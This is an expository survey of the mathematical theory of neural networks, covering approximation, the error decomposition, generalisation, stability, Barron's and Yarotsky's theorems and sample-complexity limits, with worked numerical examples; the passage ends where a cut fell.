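# Mathematical guarantees for neural networks: approximation, generalisation, stability and their reach in safety-critical use

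## Neural networks and what it means to guarantee their behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as scores for the objects the image might show. A training procedure uses examples to set the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first artificial neuron in 1943. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, rose to prominence after 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat all competing approaches in an image-recognition contest (Petersen and Zech, 2024, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). Engineers now use it in speech recognition, medical diagnostics and autonomous driving.

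Since a network is a function, mathematicians can prove theorems about it. Approximation theory deals with what networks can express, optimisation theory with training, and probability and statistics with performance on new data. The study of stability draws on functional analysis and the theory of dynamical systems. Ye (2026) divides the subject roughly this way in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, and adds that theory lagged far behind practice for much of the past fifteen years. People often call theorems from all these branches "guarantees", although they concern quite different things. For example, a proof that an excellent network exists does not establish anything about the particular network a hospital has bought.

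### A network small enough to compute by hand

The basic unit, a neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A widely used choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A feedforward ReLU network arranges its neurons in layers, and each layer receives only the outputs of the layer before it:

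$$\Phi(x) = T_L(\rho(T_{L-1}(\cdots \rho(T_1(x))\cdots))), \qquad T_\ell(x) = W_\ell x + b_\ell .$$

Here ρ applies max(0, ·) to every coordinate, and the entries of the matrices $W_\ell$ and the vectors $b_\ell$ are the parameters. Without ρ, the composition would be a single affine map, a weighted sum plus a constant.

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$\Phi(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12).$$

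The network has seven parameters: two input weights (both 1), two hidden biases (0 and −½), two output weights (2 and −4) and an output bias (0). At x = 0.75 the hidden neurons give 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Between 0 and 1 the graph is a tent, rising from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5 and falling back to 0. The graph of every ReLU network is likewise continuous and made of flat pieces.

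Suppose that the tent is an unknown target, that six of the parameters already have the right values, and that the second output weight, a, starts at −3 instead of −4. There are two training examples, x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, both with the target value 0.5. The network returns the correct value for the first and 0.75 for the second. A loss function measures the error on each example. With the squared loss, the average is (0 + 0.25²)/2, or about 0.031. Gradient descent computes the derivative of this average with respect to a and moves a in the direction that reduces the loss. The derivative is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so a step size of 4 moves a from −3 to −3.25, and the average loss drops to about 0.018. Each further step closes a quarter of the remaining distance to −4.

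In practice each step changes all the parameters at once and, because there may be millions of examples, uses only a small random batch of them (stochastic gradient descent). The toy problem is also easy because the loss as a function of a alone is a parabola, so going downhill leads to the minimum. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, give a typical theorem for convex functions in general: under suitable bounds on the gradients and the search region, K steps of stochastic gradient descent bring the expected loss within 1/√K of its minimum. With all seven parameters free, the loss is no longer convex, and the descent may stop at a point where the loss is above its minimum.

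Kutyniok (2022) describes the usual workflow in four steps in *The mathematics of artificial intelligence*, her survey for that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. The engineer splits the data into a training set and a test set, chooses an architecture (the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation), trains the network, and measures its performance on the test set, which was not used in training. If the test set here is the single point x = 0.9 with target 0.2, the network with a = −3 returns 0.6 and fails, while the network that training approaches returns 0.2.

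### Risk, and the three sources of error

A test set is finite, whereas the user cares about all the cases still to come. Learning theory therefore posits a probability distribution from which the training examples and the future cases all come, independently of one another. The risk of a function f is its average loss ℓ over that distribution, and the empirical risk is its average loss over the m training examples:

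$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)], \qquad \hat R(f) = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The difference between the two, R(f) − R̂(f), is the generalisation gap. Training can lower only the empirical risk, because nobody knows the distribution.

How far can the trained network fall short of the best possible predictor? Let F be the set of functions that the architecture can represent, $f_S$ the network that training returns, and $f_F$ the member of F with the smallest risk. Let R* be the smallest risk of any function whatever, which is above zero if the data contain noise. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

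$$R(f_S) - R^* = [R(f_S) - \hat R(f_S)] + [\hat R(f_S) - \hat R(f_F)] + [\hat R(f_F) - R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) - R^*].$$

The last bracket is the approximation error, the price of having chosen this architecture. The second is at most the optimisation error, the amount by which the empirical risk of the trained network exceeds the lowest value available in F. The remaining two brackets compare risk with empirical risk for a single function. Each is at most the largest such difference over the whole of F, and this worst difference is the estimation error (many texts, including Berner and colleagues' survey, call it the generalisation error). Hence

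$$R(f_S) - R^* \le \varepsilon_{\text{optimisation}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{estimation}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approximation}} .$$

For the tent, with inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], an architecture with two hidden neurons has an approximation error of zero. With only one hidden neuron, the graph can bend just once, and the best fit has a mean-square error of about 0.057, not much better than the 0.083 from always outputting ½. More data or training cannot reduce the error below 0.057. More neurons lower the approximation error, but they also enlarge F, so the worst difference over F tends to grow.

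None of this is possible without assumptions about the data. The same survey states a "no free lunch" theorem for classification. For any learning algorithm and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and decreases, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's expected risk exceeds R* by at least the m-th number in the sequence for every sample size m. Every useful bound on the risk therefore contains a condition on the target or the distribution, and anyone who relies on the bound has to ask whether the condition holds.

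### A narrow spike

Risk is an average, so it can be small even when the error is large on some inputs. The mean-square error of a network Φ against a target g is the average of (Φ(x) − g(x))² over the inputs, while the uniform error is the largest value of |Φ(x) − g(x)| at any input. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a function may approximate its target well in the mean-square sense and still behave badly on regions of negligible probability.

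Three more hidden neurons are enough to show this. For a small width δ and a location p, the function

$$s(x) = \tfrac1\delta\left[\max(0, x - p + \delta) - 2\max(0, x - p) + \max(0, x - p - \delta)\right]$$

is zero except between p − δ and p + δ, where it rises to 1 and returns. Put p = 0.3 and δ = 0.001, and add this spike to the tent. The new network agrees with the tent at both training examples and at the test example, so its empirical risk is zero and its test result perfect. Over evenly spread inputs its mean absolute error is δ = 0.001 and its mean-square error is 2δ/3, about 0.0007. At x = 0.3 it returns 1.6 where the right answer is 0.6.

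A larger test set is more likely to expose the fault, but it may still miss it. The probability that every input misses the spike is 82% for a hundred random inputs and about 13% for a thousand. The chance of hitting a spike can fall very quickly as the number of input variables grows. With ten variables, a spike confined to a tenth of the range of each occupies one ten-billionth of the input space.

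Ordinary training produces milder versions of the same thing. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of an oscillating function of one variable. The network's mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as great. They say that a small average error is not enough for face-recognition logins, for solving differential equations numerically, or for any use in which the deployed network's inputs follow a different distribution from its training data.

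A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The tent has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the steepness of its sides, and the spike alone has one of 1/δ = 1,000. A function with Lipschitz constant K needs a distance of at least 1/K to rise by 1, so a bound on K rules out narrow spikes. The ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For the tent this product is √2 × √20, about 6.3, which is more than three times the true value of 2 even though the network has only two layers.

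### Four statements that share one name

Approximation theorems state that for every target function g in some class and every tolerance ε, there exist parameters with which the network stays within ε of g. The universal approximation theorem is one example, covering all continuous functions on a closed and bounded region. The parameters may depend on complete knowledge of g. These theorems involve neither a training sample nor an algorithm, so Kutyniok describes this line of research as the analysis of an architecture's best-case performance.

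A generalisation bound, by contrast, applies to the network that training returns. Under such a bound, with a probability of at least 95%, or another chosen level, over the draw of the m training examples, the risk is at most the empirical risk plus a stated margin. Many proofs establish this inequality for every network of the architecture at once, so it holds for whichever one training returns. The guarantee concerns random samples from one fixed distribution, and individual inputs affect it only through the average. The tent with its spike is consistent with an excellent bound of this kind. But if all the inputs in service lay between 0.299 and 0.301, its mean absolute error would rise from 0.001 to 0.5, and the bound would no longer apply because the distribution would have changed.

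A stability theorem applies to one fixed network at one input x and covers every perturbation up to a certain size. Suppose a device accepts an input when the output of the tent exceeds ½. At x = ½ the output is 1, and since the Lipschitz constant is 2, no input closer than 0.25 can bring it down to ½. With the cruder constant of 6.3, the provable distance shrinks to 0.08. The calculation uses neither probability nor the correct answer, so a network that misclassifies x may still have a valid stability proof at x. The guarantee also depends on which perturbations are allowed. Zhao observes that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model, which specifies the changes an adversary can make, and that natural shifts in the data do not supply one.

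Computation raises a separate issue, because a good network may exist without any practical way to find it. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, list two properties that deep learning needs in order to be efficient: networks must be able to approximate the target well, and some procedure must be able to reconstruct the target accurately from relatively few samples. These differ in the order of the quantifiers. An existence theorem allows the network to be chosen to fit a given target, whereas an algorithmic guarantee requires a single procedure, fixed in advance, that achieves the stated error for every target in the class using only the target's values at m points. Grohs and Voigtlaender allow any rule for turning those m values into an answer, however long it takes to run. Their impossibility results therefore cover every training method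 that works from samples, but their positive results are weaker, because a rule that exists in this sense may be far too slow to use. For some problems, no digital algorithm can reach arbitrary accuracy, however many samples it uses or however long it runs.

### Reliability, and the mathematicians who took it up

"Reliability" is used loosely in writing about artificial intelligence. Here it has the sense given by Kutyniok (2025) in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, a column for the *Harvard Data Science Review*. She begins with accidents involving robots and vehicles, hacked systems, privacy and biased decisions, and argues that the remedy is a mathematical understanding that yields guarantees as error bounds, as is customary in many parts of computer science and engineering. Her account has five parts. The first three are expressivity, learning and generalisation,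 which correspond to the approximation, optimisation and estimation errors. The fourth is explainability, which means identifying the features of an input that led a trained network to its decision, when the training data may be inaccessible. Kutyniok insists that methods of explanation must themselves be reliable, which she says is often ignored. The fifth is the limits of computation on digital hardware. She also wants regulatory terms such as the "right to explanation" expressed mathematically, so that certification against rules such as the EU's AI Act could be automated.

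The scheme describes the research well, but it places robustness to small input changes under generalisation. The spike is a reason to treat the two separately, since the estimation term provides bounds on average error, while a stability proof covers every input in a neighbourhood. Explainability corresponds to none of the terms in the error decomposition.

Kutyniok's background is in applied harmonic analysis, the study of how to build functions out of simple components such as waves or wavelets (short, localised waves). Researchers in this field and in approximation theory had long asked how many components it takes to reproduce a given kind of function to a given accuracy. The same question applies to neural networks, with parameters in place of components. Specialists in imaging also had a practical reason to turn to learned methods, because they had to reconstruct pictures from incomplete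 measurements without a precise mathematical model of what an image is. Kutyniok suggests that theirs may have been the first area of mathematics to embrace these methods.

Mathematicians stayed interested because the methods worked when it seemed they should not. Petersen and Zech recall an initial consensus among their colleagues that nobody understood why. Training solves a non-convex problem with no guarantee of finding the minimum, very large networks fit their training data without the expected loss of accuracy on new data, and high-dimensional inputs seem to do less harm than classical theory predicts. At the field's main conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said that machine learning had become "a form of alchemy", and an argument followed over how much theory existed and whether anyone needed it. Progress since then has been uneven, and in 2022 Kutyniok judged expressivity perhaps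 the richest area in mathematical results and generalisation perhaps the least explored and most difficult.

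## Which functions a network can represent, and how large it must be

Whether a network can approximate a target function, and how large it must be to do so, depends on what we assume about the target. Most of the theorems below differ mainly in that assumption.

### Universal approximation

Take a closed and bounded set K of inputs and a continuous activation function ρ. The universal approximation theorem, which several groups proved in different versions from 1989 onwards, concerns networks with one hidden layer. For every continuous target g on K and every ε > 0, there are a number n and parameters $a_j, w_j, b_j$ with

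$$\Big|\,g(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x + b_j)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } x \in K,$$

if and only if ρ is not a polynomial. The error here is uniform.

One direction is easy to prove. If ρ is a polynomial of degree q, every such sum is also a polynomial of degree at most q, however many neurons it has. When q = 2, for example, the sum is at best a parabola, which cannot follow a sine wave closely. ReLU neurons with a single input between 0 and 1 illustrate the other direction. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, notes that if g has Lipschitz constant 1, then joining T + 1 equally spaced points on its graph with straight lines gives an error of at most 1/T. Each line segment needs one neuron, so 100 neurons keep the error to at most 0.01.

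The general proof, which Berner and colleagues sketch, is by contradiction. If the sums could not approximate every continuous function, there would be a nonzero signed measure on K against which every neuron integrates to zero. For an S-shaped activation, very steep neurons approximate steps, and sums of steps approximate waves. The measure would therefore integrate to zero against every wave, so it would have to be zero, which is a contradiction. The proof does not give the parameters or a value of n. Kutyniok finds the theorem unsatisfactory for this reason, and also because it does not explain why depth matters.

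The universal approximation theorem does not limit the size or precision of the weights. Berner and colleagues mention that, with specially designed activation functions, a network of one fixed size can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. The digits of the weights then encode all the information about the target, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard the target is to approximate. Fitting a finite sample is easier still. With any continuous non-polynomial activation, m hidden neurons can exactly reproduce any labels, even random ones, on m distinct inputs.

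The condition on ρ changes when the network can be deep. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very broad class of feedforward architectures, including transformers, is universal if and only if it contains some non-affine nonlinearity. For example, a network with activation t² and one hidden layer produces only quadratic polynomials. Stacked layers can square a square and multiply two numbers, so they produce polynomials of every degree, which can approximate any continuous function. Universality is therefore a very weak property that nearly every architecture in use has.

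### The curse of dimensionality

To get a size, one has to assume something about the target. The classical assumption is smoothness. Suppose that g is defined on the cube [0, 1]^d and that all its partial derivatives up to order k are at most 1 in absolute value. Divide the cube into small cubes of side h. Within each of them, a Taylor polynomial of degree k − 1 matches g to within a constant times h^k. An error of ε therefore requires h to be about ε^{1/k}, and the number of small cubes, each with its own polynomial, is

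$$h^{-d} = \varepsilon^{-d/k}.$$

The number of variables stands in the exponent. For ε = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, the count comes to:

| Variables d | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^50 | 10^10 |
| 784 | 10^784 | 10^392 | 10^78 |

The last row corresponds to the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 28 × 28 pixels and are among the smallest benchmark images. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Networks with one hidden layer of n neurons and a smooth activation can achieve an error of order n^{−k/d}, the same rate as splines, the classical piecewise polynomials. This matches the best classical method, but the number of neurons needed for a given error still grows exponentially with the dimension d.

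### Yarotsky's construction

The graph of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so it is less obvious how such a network could approximate a Taylor polynomial. Yarotsky's solution starts from the tent function of the previous section, here called h. Each further composition with h doubles the number of teeth, so the s-fold composition $h_s$ is a sawtooth with 2^{s−1} teeth.

Let $q_m$ be the function that joins the points of the parabola x² at 2^m + 1 equally spaced inputs. Over an interval of length δ, the chord lies above the parabola by at most δ²/4, at the midpoint. With δ = 2^{−m} the error of $q_m$ is thus 2^{−2m−2}. Passing from $q_{m-1}$ to $q_m$ leaves the old points where they were and lowers the graph by 2^{−2m} at each new midpoint. The difference is a sawtooth, $q_{m-1} - q_m = h_m/4^m$, and adding up the differences from $q_0(x) = x$ gives

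$$q_m(x) = x - \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{h_s(x)}{4^s}.$$

For m = 9 the error is 2^{−20}, about one millionth. If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, each new sawtooth takes two neurons, and from the second layer on a third neuron carries the running total. The network therefore has 26 neurons in nine hidden layers. A single hidden layer of n neurons produces at most n + 1 straight pieces, and a straight piece of length δ misses the parabola by at least δ²/8 somewhere. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs at least 362 neurons for the same accuracy. For an error of 2^{−40}, about one trillionth, the deep network uses 56 neurons, while the shallow one needs at least some 370,000.

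Multiplication follows from squaring, because

$$xy = 2\Big(\frac{x+y}{2}\Big)^2 - \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{y^2}{2}.$$

Three copies of the squaring network with m = 9 multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 with an error below three millionths. For a smooth function of d variables, Yarotsky lays a grid over the cube and places a bump at each grid point. Each bump is a product of d trapezoids, one per variable, and together the bumps add up to 1 everywhere. He multiplies each bump by the Taylor polynomial of the target at that point and sums the results. All the products go through multiplication networks, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The whole network has at most

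$$c\,\varepsilon^{-d/k}\,(\ln(1/\varepsilon) + 1)$$

weights and approximates every target in the smoothness class to within ε at every input. A single architecture serves the entire class, and only the weights change with the target.

The constant c depends on d and k and can be enormous. For ten variables, two derivatives and ε = 0.1, the rate alone gives a size of 10^5. But the proof's bound on the Taylor error includes a factor of 2^d d^k/k!, here 51,200, so the grid needs about a thousand intervals along each axis, or some 10^30 points. A more careful proof could improve on this, but such theorems describe how the size grows as ε shrinks and are no use for sizing an actual network.

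### Lower bounds, and weights that jump

Yarotsky also gives lower bounds. If the weights must depend continuously on the target function, a 1989 theorem of DeVore and others implies that any method needs at least on the order of ε^{−d/k} weights. His construction meets this condition because the weights that vary are derivatives of the target at the grid points. It is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

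Without continuity, the lower bound is weaker, with half the exponent. A fixed architecture that serves the whole class then needs at least on the order of ε^{−d/(2k)} weights. The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the architecture can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. For k = 1, networks can reach this limit. According to *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019), Yarotsky proved in 2018 that ReLU networks with W weights and a depth proportional to W approximate functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant to within about W^{−2/d}, whereas continuous methods reach only W^{−1/d}.

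With the faster rate, two nearly identical targets may get completely different weights, so anyone who knows the target only up to measurement error could not tell which weights to use. The faster rate also does not remove the curse of dimensionality. For 784 variables and an error of 0.1, it reduces the number of weights needed from 10^784 to 10^392.

Tailoring the network to one target function does not help in general. Yarotsky proves that for every d and k, the class contains a function for which even a tailored architecture needs at least on the order of ε^{−d/(9k)} weights at arbitrarily small ε. A fixed number of derivatives is therefore too weak an assumption for high-dimensional problems, with or without neural networks.

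### Barron's theorem

In 1993 Andrew Barron replaced derivatives by a condition on frequencies. Write the target as a superposition of waves, where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of each wave and the Fourier transform ĝ(ω) its strength:

$$g(x) = \int \hat g(\omega)\, e^{i\omega\cdot x}\, d\omega, \qquad C = \int |\omega|\,|\hat g(\omega)|\, d\omega .$$

The Barron class consists of the functions for which C is finite. For any such function, and any probability distribution μ of inputs on a ball of radius r around the origin, there is a network $g_n$ with one hidden layer of n neurons and

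$$\int |g(x) - g_n(x)|^2\, d\mu(x) \le \frac{(2rC)^2}{n}.$$

The dimension d does not appear. The lecture notes *Harmonic Perspectives* outline the proof, which treats the target as an average and estimates that average by random sampling.

Begin with the Fourier integral. Subtract g(0), which the output bias can supply, and write ĝ(ω) as |ĝ(ω)| times a phase $e^{i\theta(\omega)}$. For a real-valued target this leaves

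$$g(x) - g(0) = \int \big[\cos(\omega\cdot x + \theta) - \cos\theta\big]\,|\hat g(\omega)|\, d\omega .$$

The function p(ω) = |ω||ĝ(ω)|/C is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density. Dividing and multiplying by |ω| turns the integral into an expectation over frequencies drawn from p:

$$g(x) - g(0) = C\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim p}\,[u_\omega(x)], \qquad u_\omega(x) = \frac{\cos(\omega\cdot x + \theta) - \cos\theta}{|\omega|}.$$

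Next, replace the waves by neurons. Each $u_\omega$ varies only in the direction of ω. Let t be the coordinate in that direction, which on the ball lies between −r and r. As a function of t, $u_\omega$ is zero at t = 0 and its slope never exceeds 1, because the division by |ω| cancels the frequency. One can build such a function from infinitely many tiny steps, placing at each position s a step whose height is the slope there. Drawing s uniformly from [−r, r] as well as ω from p therefore gives

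$$g(x) - g(0) = \mathbb{E}\,[Z(x)],$$

where Z is a single step-shaped neuron multiplied by a coefficient of at most 2rC in absolute value.

Finally, we draw n such neurons independently and average them. At every x the average has the right mean, and its variance is that of a single neuron divided by n, so at most (2rC)²/n. Averaging over x shows that the expected mean-square error is also at most (2rC)²/n. At least one set of n neurons must therefore have an error no larger than this, and that set gives the network in the theorem. With ReLU activation, a pair of neurons with steep and opposite slopes can replace each step function.

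For r = 1 and C = 10 the bound is 400/n. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 means a mean-square error of 0.01, so 40,000 neurons suffice in any dimension. The number of variables only affects how many weights each neuron has. With 784 inputs the network has about 31 million parameters, compared with 10^784 for the table. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes four million neurons. The guarantee covers only the average error over μ, so a function with a narrow spike, like the one added to the tent earlier, can satisfy it. Drawing the neurons also requires ĝ, which is unknown in a learning problem.

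### Where the dimension can hide

Both r and C in the bound may depend on d. The corners of the cube [−1, 1]^d lie at a distance of √d from the centre, so r = 28 for 784 variables. For the Gaussian bump exp(−|x|²/2), the density p(ω) is proportional to |ω| times a standard normal density, and C is about √d, which is again 28. This growth is harmless because the number of neurons remains polynomial in d.

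Belonging to this class is a stronger condition than it looks, because a finite C requires g to have a continuous gradient whose length never exceeds C. The tent is excluded because it has a kink, although two ReLU neurons represent it exactly. To guarantee a finite C from square-integrable derivatives alone, a function must have more than d/2 + 1 of them, which is 394 for 784 variables. With that many derivatives, the classical count ε^{−d/k} is also about ε^{−2}, as in Barron's theorem. Seen this way, the theorem avoids an exponent that grows with the dimension by assuming more smoothness as the dimension grows.

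C can also grow exponentially for quite simple functions. Take

$$g(x) = \cos(\sin x_1 + \sin x_2 + \cdots + \sin x_d),$$

which is the real part of a product of d factors $e^{i \sin x_j}$. Being periodic, it has a sum of waves in place of the integral. The absolute Fourier coefficients of each factor add up to about 1.92, so those of the product add up to about 1.92^d, and taking the real part only halves the total. For d = 40 this makes C greater than 10^11. On a ball that contains the cube [−π, π]^40, Barron's bound then gives a network of more than 10^27 neurons for a root-mean-square error of 0.1. The bound is only an upper limit, and it does not prove that so many are necessary.

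### What depth adds

A network with two hidden layers can approximate the same function to within 0.1 at every input, using about 2,650 neurons. The first layer approximates each of the 40 sines by 63 straight pieces. The second receives their sum, a number between −40 and 40, and approximates the cosine by 127 pieces. The interpolation error is at most 0.00125 for each sine and 0.05 for the cosine, so the total error is at most 0.1.

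Eldan and Shamir proved in 2016 that the extra layer is necessary for a related family of functions, which depend on x only through its length |x|. As Berner and colleagues present the theorem, for every sufficiently large d some function of this kind is the output of a network with two hidden layers and a width of order d^5, but a network with one hidden layer stays at least a fixed mean-square distance from it unless its width is exponential in d. One hidden layer falls short because each neuron varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a line through the origin. The input distribution in the proof thickens each line into a tube. The target function's energy is spread over a shell of high frequencies in all directions, and in high dimensions a moderate number of tubes covers almost none of that shell.

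Depth also helps with functions of a single variable, as the squaring network showed. Matus Telgarsky observed that composing s copies of the tent function produces 2^s straight pieces with only 2s neurons. A network with one hidden layer produces at most one more piece than it has neurons. Yarotsky uses this to show that approximating any nonlinear function with two continuous derivatives to within ε takes at least on the order of ε^{−1/(2H)} neurons in a ReLU network with a fixed number H of hidden layers. Very smooth functions need far fewer neurons if the depth can grow with the required accuracy.

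These results do not remove the curse of dimensionality in general. For the class of functions with k derivatives, adding depth does not change the exponent d/k as long as the weights vary continuously with the target. The function and input distribution in Eldan and Shamir's theorem were constructed for the proof, and it remains open how many practical problems resemble them. Extra layers help most clearly when the target is a composition of simple steps, such as the cosine of a sum of sines.

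### Matching wavelets and shearlets

Images suggest another kind of assumption, because a photograph is smooth over large areas but jumps at the edges of objects, and so has few derivatives as a whole. Kutyniok describes the standard model, called cartoon-like functions. Each is the sum of a smooth function on the plane and a second smooth function that is set to zero outside a closed curve of bounded curvature. The question is how closely a combination of N simple building blocks can approximate such an image in the mean-square sense.

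Wavelets do poorly here because they are supported on small squares, and covering an edge of length 1 with squares of side h takes about 1/h of them. A curve of bounded curvature deviates from its tangent by only about h over a distance of √h, so about 1/√h rectangles of size h by √h can cover the edge if each has the right orientation. Shearlets have this elongated shape. The system scales one axis by 2^j and the other by 2^{j/2}, and it sets the orientation by shearing. With N shearlets the root-mean-square error is at most of order N^{−1}(log N)^{3/2}, and no reasonable system can improve on order N^{−1}.

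Bölcskei, Grohs, Kutyniok and Petersen proved in 2019 that networks do as well. They build a small subnetwork that approximates one building block. Scaling, shearing and shifting the block are affine maps, which the first layer can carry out, so copies of this subnetwork can approximate all the other blocks. Placing N copies side by side and adding their outputs comes close to the best approximation by N shearlets. With a suitable activation function, the resulting network has on the order of N nonzero weights and an error of N^{−1+η}, where η > 0 can be arbitrarily small. The same method works for wavelets and every other affine system, meaning any family obtained from a few functions by affine changes of the input.

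They also proved that no network can do fundamentally better. A network with M nonzero weights, each stored to moderate precision, can be written as a string of bits whose length is roughly proportional to M. Approximating every function in a class to within ε requires enough different strings to tell the functions apart. Each class has an exponent γ, given by information theory, and the number of nonzero weights must grow at least about as fast as ε^{−γ}. The bound holds for any learning algorithm or other rule that assigns networks to target functions. For cartoon-like functions γ is 1, so the construction is essentially optimal in its use of memory. The limit on precision rules out constructions that store extra information in the digits of the weights.

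This result shows that a network never has to be much worse than the best known system for images. It does not explain why networks often do better than shearlets on real pictures.

### Translating algorithms into networks

Kratsios and colleagues object that smoothness is a poor measure of how hard a function is to approximate. The square root on [0, 1] and a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged trajectory of a particle in random motion, have nearly the same classical regularity. The usual theorems therefore give about ε^{−2} neurons for both, although the square root is steep only near zero and the path is rough everywhere.

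One way to measure the difficulty of a function is by the length of a calculation that produces it. The calculation is a circuit of elementary operations, such as addition, multiplication, division, roots and maxima, without loops. The main theorem in this approach turns the circuit into a neural network by replacing each operation with a small network and keeping the wiring. A circuit accurate to within ε becomes a network accurate to within 2ε, with explicit bounds on depth, width and the number of nonzero parameters. For the square root, the number of nonzero parameters drops to about ε^{−1}.

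A network that follows a known algorithm can be far smaller than a general approximation theorem suggests. Finding shortest routes in a road network is an example. The input is the list of distances between k towns, and the output is the length of the shortest route between each pair. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm takes each town v in turn as a possible stopover and replaces the distance from i to j with the distance via v if that is shorter. For ten towns this takes a thousand steps. A ReLU network can perform each step exactly, because the step needs only addition and a minimum, and min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). An approximation theorem that uses only the Lipschitz constant has to cover every function with that constant in 45 variables, one for each pair of towns. For an error of 0.1, and with weights that depend continuously on the target function, it gives a network with 10^45 parameters.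 For architectures with other nonlinearities, Kratsios and colleagues obtain a network size that grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the error, whereas the size in the general theorem grows as a power of 1/ε with an exponent proportional to k².

An algorithm that takes many steps translates into a correspondingly large network. The standard exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, for example, takes about k²2^k steps for k cities, or some 400 million for 20 cities. The approach also requires an algorithm, or at least an idea of how many steps one would take. For tasks such as recognising a tumour in a scan, nobody has a short explicit procedure, so the theorem gives no estimate of the network's size.

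### How much this explains

*Harmonic Perspectives* presents Barron's theorem and related results as the foundations that explain why networks routinely solve high-dimensional problems. This is at least partly right, because a method that needed 10^784 parameters could not work. Part of any explanation must be that networks of feasible size can approximate the functions of practical interest. Kutyniok reports such a theorem for differential equations with many physical parameters. The size of a network that maps the parameters to the solution need only grow polynomially in the number of parameters and the size of the discretised solution. Numerical experiments suggest that trained networks also avoid the curse of dimensionality on these problems.

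The usual reply is that approximation theorems describe only the best case. *Approximation Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Davis and Motamed, 2022) separates three questions: how well the best network of a given architecture can do, how to choose the architecture and the sample points, and how to train a network that generalises. The survey covers only the first. Zhao also places approximation before training. In 2022, Kutyniok considered an analysis of training and generalisation out of reach for her example.

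There are two further reasons to doubt that approximation theory explains the success of deep learning. First, the theorems apply only if the target function belongs to the class, and for tasks such as image recognition nobody can verify this, since computing C would require knowing the function. Second, other methods approximate just as well. Splines achieve the same rates for smooth functions, and shearlets do so for cartoon-like functions. Kratsios and colleagues conclude from their own theorems that nearly all architectures meet this baseline, and that they should be compared on properties such as stability, symmetry and optimisation. On this evidence, approximation theory establishes a necessary condition for success, and the rest of the explanation has to come from other branches of the theory.

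Lower bounds are in one respect more useful for guarantees than existence theorems, because they also apply to trained networks. If networks of a given size cannot approximate every function in a class to the required tolerance, no amount of data or training can guarantee that tolerance across the class at that size. A particular function in the class may still be easy to approximate.

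## How many samples are needed to find a good network

Even if a small network approximates the target well, training still has to find it using only the target's values at the sample points. For polynomials, roughly n samples are enough to fix n parameters, just as two points fix a straight line, but for neural networks n samples can be far too few. In 2021, Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter found in experiments that common training algorithms did not reach the rates in the approximation theorems, and they called this discrepancy the theory-to-practice gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender then proved that on some natural classes of functions no algorithm can reach those rates.

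### Two rates for one class of functions

The class $U_\alpha$ contains the functions that networks approximate easily. For a fixed number α > 0, a function f on the cube [0, 1]^d belongs to $U_\alpha$ if its values lie between −1 and 1 and if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights stays within n^{−α} of f at every input. With α = 2, for example, ten weights give an error of at most 0.01 and a hundred weights give at most 0.0001. The networks may have at most L layers, counting the output layer, so L = 3 allows two hidden layers. Their weights may not exceed a fixed constant.

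An algorithm is again any rule that turns the exact values of f at m points of its choice into an approximation A(f). The points and the rule may be random, in which case the expected error counts. The best achievable rate is the largest β (strictly, the supremum) for which some algorithm satisfies

$$\sup_{f \in U_\alpha} \|f - A(f)\| \le C\,m^{-\beta}$$

for every m, with a constant C that does not depend on m. For the uniform error and L ≥ 3, Grohs and Voigtlaender determine it exactly:

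$$\beta = \frac1d \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor L/2 \rfloor}.$$

The rate is always below 1/d, however large α is. With ten variables, two hidden layers and α = 2, it is 1/15. Constants aside, a network with ten weights can achieve a uniform error of 0.01, but finding a network that accurate takes 10^30 samples. As α grows without limit, the number of samples needed only falls towards 10^20.

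Extra depth makes networks more efficient, as the previous section showed, but it also lets them produce steeper functions, which are harder to identify from samples. If the number of layers has no limit, β is zero, so the guaranteed error does not shrink like any power of m. Allowing the weights to grow like n^θ has a similar effect, because it adds a term θL to the denominator.

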